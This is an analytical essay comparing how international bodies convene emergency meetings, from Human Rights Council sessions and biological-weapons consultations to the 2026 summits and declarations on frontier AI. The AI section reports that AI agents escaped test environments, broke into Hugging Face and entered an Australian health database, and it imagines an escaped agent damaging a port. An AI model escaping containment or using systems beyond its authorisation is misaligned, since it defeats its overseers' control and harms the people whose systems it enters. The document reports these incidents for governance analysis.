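The Human Rights Council's defenders can point out that several of the nine sessions followed wars in which many civilians died, and that the Security Council was often blocked. On 11 November 2006, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution after Israeli shells killed 19 civilians in the Gazan town of Beit Hanoun. The Human Rights Council met about the shelling four days later. Russia and China repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria, which is second in the table.

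Only three of the Council's 27 special sessions since the start of 2010 concerned Israel, and none has since May 2021, despite the war in Gaza. Selective targeting therefore describes the first few years much better than the record since. But special sessions are only part of the Council's work, and a Brookings study (2016) found that Israel and the Palestinian territories still dominated its work on individual countries. When the war in Gaza began, supporters of the Palestinians also had the Assembly's open emergency session and a permanent inquiry, so they had less need of another special session.

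### Investigations and conduct

The Council has often used special sessions to set up inquiries, including those on Libya and Syria in 2011, the Palestinian territories in 2018 and 2021, and Iran in 2022. The 2021 inquiry was still reporting in June 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026). But the Council has also created inquiries at regular sessions, including those on North Korea in 2013 and Eritrea in 2014, so the main advantage of a special session is that an inquiry can start sooner.

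States that meet quickly can also judge poorly. In May 2009, days after Sri Lanka's civil war ended, the Human Rights Council held a special session and adopted a resolution largely favourable to the government, whose forces had killed thousands of civilians. The Council did not order a comprehensive investigation of abuses by both sides until a regular session in 2014.

Evidence that these sessions restrain governments is much weaker. The Council held four on Syria between April 2011 and June 2012 while the violence grew into a civil war. The Iranian government carried out an even deadlier crackdown just over three years after the 2022 session. Marc Limon of the Universal Rights Group noted that the Council had adopted 70 resolutions on the Palestinian territories by the end of 2020, but argued that it was failing the Palestinian people. These cases don't prove that the meetings had no effect,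 because the Council tends to meet about the worst crises and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

The special session on Libya had the clearest immediate result. On 25 February 2011 it asked the General Assembly to suspend Libya from the Human Rights Council, and the Assembly did so four days later. Investigations can also have effects years later. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had violated its obligations under the Genocide Convention. The Gambia, which brought the case, had relied partly on the reports of a UN fact-finding mission. The Council had created that mission at a regular session in March 2017. It held its special session on the Rohingya that December, after more than 600,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

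## Meetings one state can demand: biological weapons and conventional forces in Europe

Any party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention or the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe can make all the others meet by asking. At the UN, a government that wants an emergency meeting usually has to find allies first. Cuba used this treaty right in 1997, and Russia used it in 2007 and 2022. None of the three meetings resolved the complaint that prompted it.

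### A right to a hearing, without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans making or keeping germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. In Article V the parties promise only to "consult one another and to cooperate" in solving problems. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how the parties turned that promise into a procedure at their periodic review conferences.

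In 1980 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting open to all. In 1991 they added time limits, which are set out in the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992). A party sends its request to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official texts. They must inform the other parties immediately, hold an informal meeting about the arrangements within 30 days, and open the formal meeting within 60 days of the request. The accused state is committed to giving a "specific, timely response", a commitment that the parties repeated in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996).

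In practice, the parties reach conclusions at these meetings only by consensus, so the accuser and the accused can each block a finding. Zanders quotes the disarmament lawyer Jozef Goldblat, who wrote in 1972 that direct consultation is "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war.

### Cuba and the crop pest, 1997

On 21 October 1996, a US State Department crop-spraying plane flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way to Grand Cayman. Cuba said the crew of an airliner saw the plane releasing an unknown substance. On 18 December, Cuban authorities found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect new to the country, in the region the plane had crossed. By mid-1997 the insect had infested about 9,000 hectares of beans, potatoes and other crops, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from EPPO, Europe's plant-protection organisation.

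Cuba's case rested on a coincidence of time and place, which VERTIC's *Cuba BW allegations* (1997) summarises. The infested area was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba nearest to any country that already had the pest, and Cuban scientists dated the insects' arrival to about the time of the flight.

The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to the airliner, and that the plane could not have sprayed anything because its spray tank had held extra fuel for the long journey. Cuba's UN ambassador, Rodríguez Parrilla (1997), disputed both explanations in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*. He argued that international aviation rules did not mention smoke signals and that the pilot had told air traffic control nothing. He also argued that the plane did not need extra fuel, since the main tanks held enough for six and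 a half hours and the flight took five and a half. The flight request had described a trip without payload, which he said meant the spray tank was empty.

These were fair reasons to doubt the American account, but they did not show that the plane had carried insects. The point about the flight request even helped the Americans, because a plane with an empty tank would have had nothing to spray.

On 30 June 1997, after trying diplomatic notes, the UN Secretary-General and the UN Disarmament Commission, Cuba asked Russia to convene a meeting. It opened in Geneva 56 days later, on 25 August. Some governments doubted whether the convention covered insects. Zanders explains in *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022) that they agreed to hear Cuba without conceding that it did, which avoided a long argument about scope before anyone had looked at the facts.

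Delegates from 81 parties attended. Cuba and the United States presented their cases on the first day, and Cuba asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed. The chairman, the British ambassador Ian Soutar, told Voice of America, in a report reproduced by FAS, that the flight and the infestation were both real but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them. In the BWC meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), the delegates recorded that some governments thought questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. The *Farmers Weekly* headline, *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997), was inaccurate, because the delegates had not dismissed the claims.

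They gave Soutar until the end of the year to try to resolve the rest. Twelve governments sent comments, and on 15 December Soutar wrote to all the parties that the case was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definitive conclusion. Either side could have requested an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from, but neither did.

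Cuba then let the matter drop. Zanders thinks the meeting managed the conflict well, because the two governments more or less accepted that they would not agree. This seems right, although the achievement was modest. Cuba's next step would have been a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

### Russia and the Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States began funding a programme to secure old Soviet weapons sites and give former weapons scientists peaceful work. Under a 2005 agreement, the programme supported Ukrainian laboratories that study dangerous diseases. Russian officials and sympathetic writers had long suggested that such laboratories were a cover for weapons research. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said that captured documents proved this.

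Russia raised the charge in the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May, according to Quinn (2022), in *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*. UN disarmament officials answered that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, though they had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Russia did not send its questions to the United States until 13 June, with a ten-day deadline. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were largely unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this and, on 29 June, requested a consultative meeting.

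The meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, with a brief procedural session. Delegates did not discuss the charges until 5 September, the 68th day. The schedule formally met the 60-day limit because the treaty set a deadline for opening the meeting but not for discussing its substance, which makes such a limit easy to meet.

In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos identifies four main items in Russia's case. Russia cited an American patent that it said had uses in biological warfare, and a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. It also pointed to the Ukrainian laboratories' funding from a US defence agency and to their pathogen collections, which it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.

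This evidence was weak. A patent describes an idea that may never be built. The convention allows pathogens in types and quantities that peaceful work justifies, so a laboratory's possession of them proves little without evidence of its purpose. The United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations over two days, arguing that the laboratories did public health work that the convention encourages. Zanders adds that many of the supposedly secret documents had been on public websites for years. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed pathogens after the invasion, as Russia said, but they were following WHO advice to prevent an accidental release.

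Only Russia claimed that the two countries had broken the convention. By Lentzos's count, eight governments, including China, Iran and Cuba, defended Russia's use of the procedure or said that questions remained. Another 42 rejected the charges, 12 took no side but supported the convention, and 25 gave no written view.

Russia did not seem to be waiting for answers. On 5 September, before Ukraine and the United States had finished replying, other delegates discovered that the Russian delegation was collecting co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. It also kept raising new issues as the others addressed the old ones.

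The delegates agreed on a factual account of the proceedings, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), which records that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. The head of the Russian delegation said most of its claims had gone unanswered. In *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Price (2022) said for the US State Department that the American delegation had exposed Russian disinformation.

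### The failed Security Council draft

Article VI lets a party complain to the Security Council about a breach, with "all possible evidence" attached. Russia was the first to use it, on 24 October 2022. It also submitted a draft resolution to create a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members, so Russia and the United States would have been investigators but Ukraine would not. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, 28 days after the vote.

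On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if nobody had opposed it. Several elected members said that a complainant could not simply bring back evidence that had failed to persuade another formal meeting. Some had asked for a precise mandate for the inquiry, and Russia had apparently ignored them.

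It is still unclear whether a permanent member can veto an inquiry of this kind. The Council's president did not describe the three negative votes as vetoes, and Zanders infers that the Council had treated the draft as procedural, though lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed. If Zanders is right, any nine members could in future start such an inquiry over a permanent member's objection.

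The dispute then spread to the convention's regular business. At the review conference that began on 28 November, Russia refused to let the final document mention the outcomes in Geneva and New York, and other governments blocked Russia's wording. The parties agreed on a work programme but not on a review of how the treaty was operating. In August 2023 Russia argued that its questions were still pending because the Geneva meeting had not reached consensus, and that a party could invoke Article V any number of times. A state can therefore reject every answer and then cite the lack of agreement as a reason to ask again.

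### Fifteen days to Vienna

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* capped the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It was meant to make a surprise attack harder. By 2007 its 30 parties had taken more than 60,000 of these weapons out of service, according to the OSCE (2007), the European security organisation.

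Under Article XXI, any party that believes "exceptional circumstances" have arisen can request an extraordinary conference, but it must give its reasons. The conference must open within 15 days and, unless the parties decide otherwise, last no more than three weeks. The article's example is a state announcing that it will leave its group of parties or join the other.

Governments had held extraordinary conferences even before the treaty fully took effect, and some were productive. In May 1992, as NTI notes, former Soviet republics divided the Soviet Union's weapons quotas among themselves. Three weeks later, an extraordinary conference in Oslo made them parties to the treaty. The delegates could work quickly because the republics had already settled the hardest question.

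The parties had settled nothing before the 2007 conference. Russia requested it on 28 May, and it opened 15 days later, on 12 June, according to the OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007). Russia complained about NATO's enlargement and about "foot-dragging" over an updated version of the treaty, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (2007). The parties had signed that version in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised.

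Russia wanted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to join the treaty, because they belonged to NATO but had no limits on the weapons stationed on their territory. It also wanted fewer restrictions on moving its own forces in the south, according to *Former Cold War Foes Fail To Agree On Arms Treaty Review* (Stoullig, 2007). These were reasonable subjects for the conference, since former Warsaw Pact members had joined NATO, which was close to the example in Article XXI.

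The 22 NATO members that were parties to the treaty proposed a final document, according to NATO's *CFE Extraordinary Conference concludes* (2007), but Russia did not accept it. The conference ended on 15 June without a joint statement. The chief Russian delegate, Anatoly Antonov, said that "no one listens to us" and would not rule out freezing Russia's participation. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO Holds Firmly at Extraordinary CFE Conference with Russia* described Russia as isolated and defeated.

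Four weeks later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. The treaty allows a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice but contains no provision for suspension. Russia stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. It formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

The conference may have been mainly a formality before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin had spoken of a moratorium in April, a month before the request, though Antonov denied on the opening day that Russia had declared one, according to RFE/RL's *Emergency Meeting On CFE Treaty Opens In Vienna* (2007). Russia may also have hoped that the threat would win concessions. Either way, the fifteen-day deadline did little to help. It allows enough time to gather delegates after a sudden event,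 but the dispute over the updated treaty was eight years old, and neither side was likely to abandon its position in two weeks.

### A stage for accusers, or a hearing for the outvoted

Critics say one-state triggers let a government use a treaty meeting as a platform. Think Global Health warned that Russia's use of Article V risked tainting the consultation procedure, and Lentzos points out that nothing prevents further requests from wasting the parties' time. The premature statement in September 2022 supports the charge of bad faith, and the failed review later that year shows that one dispute can disrupt a treaty's other work.

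But Russia could already make its accusations in the Security Council, a more prominent forum. It had done so three times before it used Article V, and as a permanent member it could continue. Without the right to demand a meeting, Cuba would not have had its hearing in 1997, while Russia could still have made its accusations in 2022. Governments used the right only twice in the 42 years after they created it, perhaps because a meeting that works by consensus offers an accuser little.

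The Geneva meeting also tested Russia's claims more thoroughly than the Council's debates had. Russia had to list its evidence, its opponents answered item by item, and dozens of governments took a position. Russia's failure in Geneva counted against it when it brought the same 310-page dossier to the Council a few weeks later. That failure was probably not the only reason for the abstentions, since UN officials had been contradicting Russia since March.

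This benefit depends on publication. Both meetings were closed to the public, but in 2022 governments published more than 70 working papers, so outsiders could compare the charges with the answers. The parties released almost nothing from the 1997 meeting, so outsiders learned much less from it.

The European treaty offers the strongest case for protecting outvoted states. If calling a conference had required support from a third of the parties, as it does in the OPCW, Russia would have needed ten signatures in 2007. Only eight of the 30 parties, including Russia, were outside NATO, so Russia could not have called a conference without help from NATO members, whose alliance it was complaining about. A third of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention would have been 62 states in 2022, far more than the handful that sympathised with Russia. Russia still left the European treaty, but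 the other parties at least heard its demands first.

On balance, the right to demand a meeting seems worth having, and the lack of any way to investigate was the greater weakness in both biological cases. That lack would also be the greater weakness in handling a charge that a foreign laboratory was secretly training a prohibited AI model, because the accused would hold most of the evidence. Soutar similarly wrote in December 1997 that Cuba's case showed the need for an effective protocol to the convention. Governments were then negotiating a protocol that would have provided for inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

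## Frontier AI in 2026: governments called together without a treaty

In 2026, no government had a treaty right to demand a meeting about AI, as Cuba and Russia had over biological weapons. Governments still met repeatedly that autumn to discuss frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), at the invitation of a president or the UN Secretary-General. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

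| Date in 2026 | Event | Who called it | The United States and China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland | Neither signed | A statement by 20 states and the European Commission |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | France | Both spoke, from opposite positions | Proposals from invited speakers |
| 25 to 26 September | Washington summit | The two presidents | Both agreed | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue |
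| 9 November | Paris Call | France | The United States took part; neither signed | A declaration, at first by six states and ten companies |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Special Summit | Barbados and the UN | An American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend | A call for investment, with no negotiated text |

### The Security Council, 23 September

France used its turn in the Security Council's rotating monthly presidency to call a briefing for ministers. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace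 and security.

The Council met between 54 and 84 days after the break-in, depending on when in July it happened. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board took 25 days to start the drafting of two treaties. Any Security Council member could have asked for a meeting sooner, but the Council has usually discussed AI when an interested government held the presidency. Britain called the first formal meeting during its presidency in July 2023, and the United States called the second during its presidency in December 2024. South Korea planned a third as the main event of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France held the presidency in the month when heads of government come to New York for the General Assembly, which made it easier to gather ministers.

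The invited speakers mostly asked for better reporting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share the full record of what their agents had done.

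Such measures would help detect and report an incident, but none would oblige governments to meet. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, speaking for the United States, said that international talks on AI must not turn into "global governance". A standing body with the power to summon governments would probably face the same objection.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

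American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during talks mainly about trade (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Five days later the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. China confirmed the agreement the next day. It came quickly, but the two presidents had already arranged to meet, so nobody had to organise a summit for it.

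The American and Chinese governments published separate descriptions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American one covers "SI incidents", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and the Chinese one covers "AI incidents", with the exchange due "in November 2026". SI stands for super intelligence, President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, so the governments probably mean the same thing. But other people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so an official who read only the American text could conclude that an ordinary model's failure did not require a call.

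Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. American officials could call promptly to say it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent, though the Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them.

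EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1986 nuclear notification convention, though vague, settled who must answer the telephone and what a government must report. The American-Chinese channel also has no role for third countries. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, and any warning about that incident would have had to reach Australia outside the channel.

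It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Two days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports this conversation but no formal session of the dialogue. The governments may regard the conversation as the promised exchange. If so, it was less substantial than what Bessent had described nine days earlier, which included exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release.

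Trump also said on 19 November that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. An incident channel can continue through such disputes because it is most useful when relations are bad, but a dialogue is easier to postpone, particularly when it depends on the presidents' travel plans.

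### The Paris Call, 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace 47 days after the Security Council briefing, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, many by video. France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration. All but France had already signed the September Call. Eleven more states had endorsed the declaration by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

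Developers could also sign the declaration, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and five smaller companies did. It therefore covers some of the leading American developers even though their government stayed out. Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls better verification, risk management, openness and incident reporting urgent. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Macron said everyone had also made commitments on sharing alerts after a serious incident. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing.

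The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair. The declaration has no penalties, and its signatories also did not agree on shared limits on risk. As a result, a company can pass or fail only by its own standards, and governments have no common threshold that would give them a reason to reconvene if it were crossed.

### The Bridgetown summit, 23 November

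Two weeks later, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would build on the momentum of the September and Paris declarations and on the concerns about AI that 135 leaders had raised at the General Assembly. He did not tie it to a particular incident. The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives and heads of national AI safety institutes. They left military uses off the agenda.

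They also planned no negotiated outcome. This avoided the kind of argument over wording that had taken up much of the OPCW's special session on Syria, and it made it easier for governments that oppose new rules to attend. But the Bridgetown summit created no obligations. It issued a Call to Action that mainly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

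This is relevant to emergencies because a government must notice an incident before it can report one. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If an agreement relied on each state to detect incidents on its own territory, many would therefore go unnoticed.

Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Gill had earlier described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

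### The call to convene states

The September Call is the document that comes closest to proposing extraordinary sessions on AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

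A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers agreed consequences when a model crosses it. The Call opens by describing recent incidents, but it proposes that sessions be convened based on what models can do, whether or not they have caused harm. In the earlier cases, the reactor accidents, gas attacks and outbreaks had all begun before anyone could ask for a meeting. Under the Call's proposal, a session could open while a dangerous ability was still confined to a laboratory.

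The signatories did not say who would set the thresholds or certify that a model had crossed one, and measuring AI ability is much harder than counting barrels of oil. "Able to" also suggests that the institution could convene states but would not have to. If its head could decide whether to do so, this power would resemble the WHO Director-General's power to convene an Emergency Committee, and would carry the same risk that an official might wait too long for fear of offending a government.

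The original signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. An institution made up only of the original signatories could set standards, but it would have no authority over the governments of the two countries where the leading developers are based.

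### A treaty awaiting ratification and a proposed compact

The Council of Europe's AI convention would let the organisation's Secretary General alone call the parties together. If the convention had been in force in July, the Secretary General could have done so over the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for France's turn to preside over the Security Council. But in October it still lacked four of the five ratifications it needs. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China took no part in the negotiations. The convention also sets no deadline for opening a requested session.

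British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the proposal the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. It has no founding treaty, so its presidency can call an extra meeting without having to satisfy a convening threshold. Saudi Arabia, which held the presidency in 2020, convened the leaders by video over COVID-19 that March, 15 days after WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic. But the presidency changes every year, and a government that wanted to avoid the subject could choose not to call a meeting during its turn. A compact could reduce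 that risk by committing members to meet after a defined event, whoever held the presidency.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits could solve the problem. Their paper for Chatham House, a London research institute, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, came out in March, before any of these meetings. They argue that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its AI companies when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training methods. Other countries worry about losing access to the technology, and international institutions lack the power to enforce rules.

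On this view, rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. A crisis would leave less time for objections and make inaction look worse than cooperation. The paper's examples include Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. The paper recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts and agree on unacceptable risks before a crisis, and that national AI safety institutes have a formal role in emergencies.

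A crisis may produce no treaty, as happened after Fukushima, and the paper itself treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Its advice to prepare is better supported, since the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions had earlier guidelines to work from.

A more serious objection is that waiting could be dangerous, because governments might not be able to recover from the first crisis. After Chernobyl, the damaged reactor stayed where it was while diplomats spent five months on the treaties. Governments might not have that much time if an AI system escaped its developers' control. A crisis could also turn the two leading powers against each other if one blamed the other for it. For this reason, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that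 if governments wait without preparing, the system they end up creating may be "badly designed and prone to failure".

The events of 2026 suggest that governments can agree on some things without a catastrophe. In March the Chatham House paper said global discussions were at a standstill. Six months later, after several incidents far short of a disaster, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious ones. The incidents probably helped, although both governments also wanted a successful summit. Like the nuclear notification duty of 1986, the channel requires little of either government and doesn't restrict anyone's research. A rule obliging the two governments to meet within a few days of an alert would require little more, so they could plausibly agree on one before a crisis. Limits on what developers may train would require much more of both governments, and Chatham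 House's pessimism about those still looks justified.

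## How many states must ask, and how long a session takes to open

Before the United States and China could promise to meet within days of an AI alert, they would have to agree on who may demand the meeting and when the deadline starts to run. Existing treaties differ widely on both points. The table lists the rules for states requesting a session, starting with those that require the least support. In many of these regimes, an executive body can also call a session, in which case states don't need to gather support for a request.

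| Body | Who may ask | Support needed | Time to gather it | Deadline for opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Emergency Committee | Only the Director-General | None | n/a | None |
| Oil agreement, management committee | Any member, after 72 hours without a finding | None | n/a | 48 hours |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Any of 35 members | None | n/a | None; normally 72 hours' notice |
| OPCW Executive Council | Any of 41 members | None | n/a | None; normally 72 hours' notice (12-hour deadline for a challenge inspection) |
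| Conventional forces treaty | Any party | None | n/a | 15 days |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any party | None | n/a | 60 days |
| UN Human Rights Council | Any member | A third | No limit | Normally 5 working days |
| OPCW Conference | Any party | A third | About 9 days, in effect | 30 days from the request |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | Any party | A third | 6 months | 90 days after support |
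| UN climate convention | Any party | A third | 6 months | None in the treaty |
| CITES | A group of parties | A third | No limit | None |
| UN General Assembly, emergency session | Any member | A majority | 30 days | 24 hours after support |
| UN General Assembly, special session | Any member | A majority | 30 days | 15 days after support |
| IAEA General Conference | Any member | A majority | 30 days | 90 days after support |
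| Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Any party | A majority | No limit | 30 days after support |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Any party | A majority | No limit | 6 months after support |
| Council of Europe AI convention (not in force) | A group of parties | A majority | No limit | None |
| Nairobi Convention | Any party or the secretariat | Two thirds | No limit | 15 to 90 days after support |

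### When the deadline starts to run

The General Assembly's rules of procedure require an emergency special session to open within 24 hours of a request from the Security Council or a majority of members, whereas the Uniting for Peace resolution only permits a session that quickly. If a single member makes the request, the Secretary-General must contact the others by the fastest means available, and they have 30 days to agree. The 24 hours start only once a majority has agreed, so the wait can be a month.

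The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the same Geneva conference negotiated, both allow 30 days for a requested session to open. The chemical weapons deadline runs from when the Director-General receives the request, while the test-ban deadline runs from "the attainment of the necessary support", according to the treaty text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing* (2026). The test-ban treaty requires support from a majority of states, rather than a third, and sets no limit on how long gathering it may take. No one has used the rule, because the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* explains.

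### The environmental formula

In environmental treaties, one party can usually request an extraordinary session, but at least a third of the parties must support the request within six months. The 1985 ozone convention contains this rule (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Conference of the Parties*), and the climate convention repeats it almost word for word (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). In the negotiations on a plastics treaty, a large group that included the African countries, the European Union and Mexico proposed the same sentence (text held by UNEP). Drafters seem to copy the formula from one treaty to the next. Even outside environmental law, the one-third rule for chemical weapons largely followed the trend in other treaties, according to IAI.

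For the ozone treaties, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties* also require the meeting to open within 90 days of reaching the necessary support, and the secretariat to give two months' notice. The process therefore takes two to about nine months. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol already meet every year. If an event is equally likely to fall on any day, a session that took the full nine months would open after the next regular meeting three times out of four.

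A few months' delay matters little for the ozone layer because the gases that damage it stay in the air for decades. The delay also gives environment ministries time to consult industry and poorer countries time to arrange a delegation. The Montreal Protocol's parties held extraordinary meetings in 2004, 2005 and 2016, but they scheduled all three at earlier regular meetings, so they did not need the formula. Six months is much too long for AI, given how often developers release new models.

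Two other environmental treaties depart from the formula. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973) also requires the support of a third of the parties, but it sets no time limit for gathering that support and no date by which the meeting must open. Parties must submit proposals to protect another species 150 days before a meeting, so a meeting called for that purpose could not open quickly. The International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Amended Nairobi Convention* requires two thirds of the parties, or seven of the ten. UNEP's *Rules of Procedure for the Meetings and Conferences of the Contracting Parties* (2018) bar the meeting from opening sooner than 15 days after they have agreed, even in an emergency.

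### Rules that count in hours

A body can meet within hours only if its members have prepared for it. Under the IAEA rules, the Board must be able "to function continuously" and each member should be ready to attend at short notice. Most members keep diplomats in Vienna. The General Assembly can rely on the missions in New York, so its rules require only 12 hours' notice of an emergency session, compared with 14 days for a special session that the Security Council has requested.

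A state without a seat on the Board usually needs a member's help to get a meeting. Iran had no seat when it asked for one over the Israeli strikes of June 2025, but Board members Russia, China and Venezuela supported its request, according to the Deccan Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog's board to meet over Israel's Iran strikes, diplomats say* (2025). Diplomats gave different accounts of which member had asked first, but a request from any one of them was enough.

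### What a third amounts to

Treaties usually say "at least one third", so fractions round up.

| Number of parties | A third | A majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 65 | 97 | 129 |
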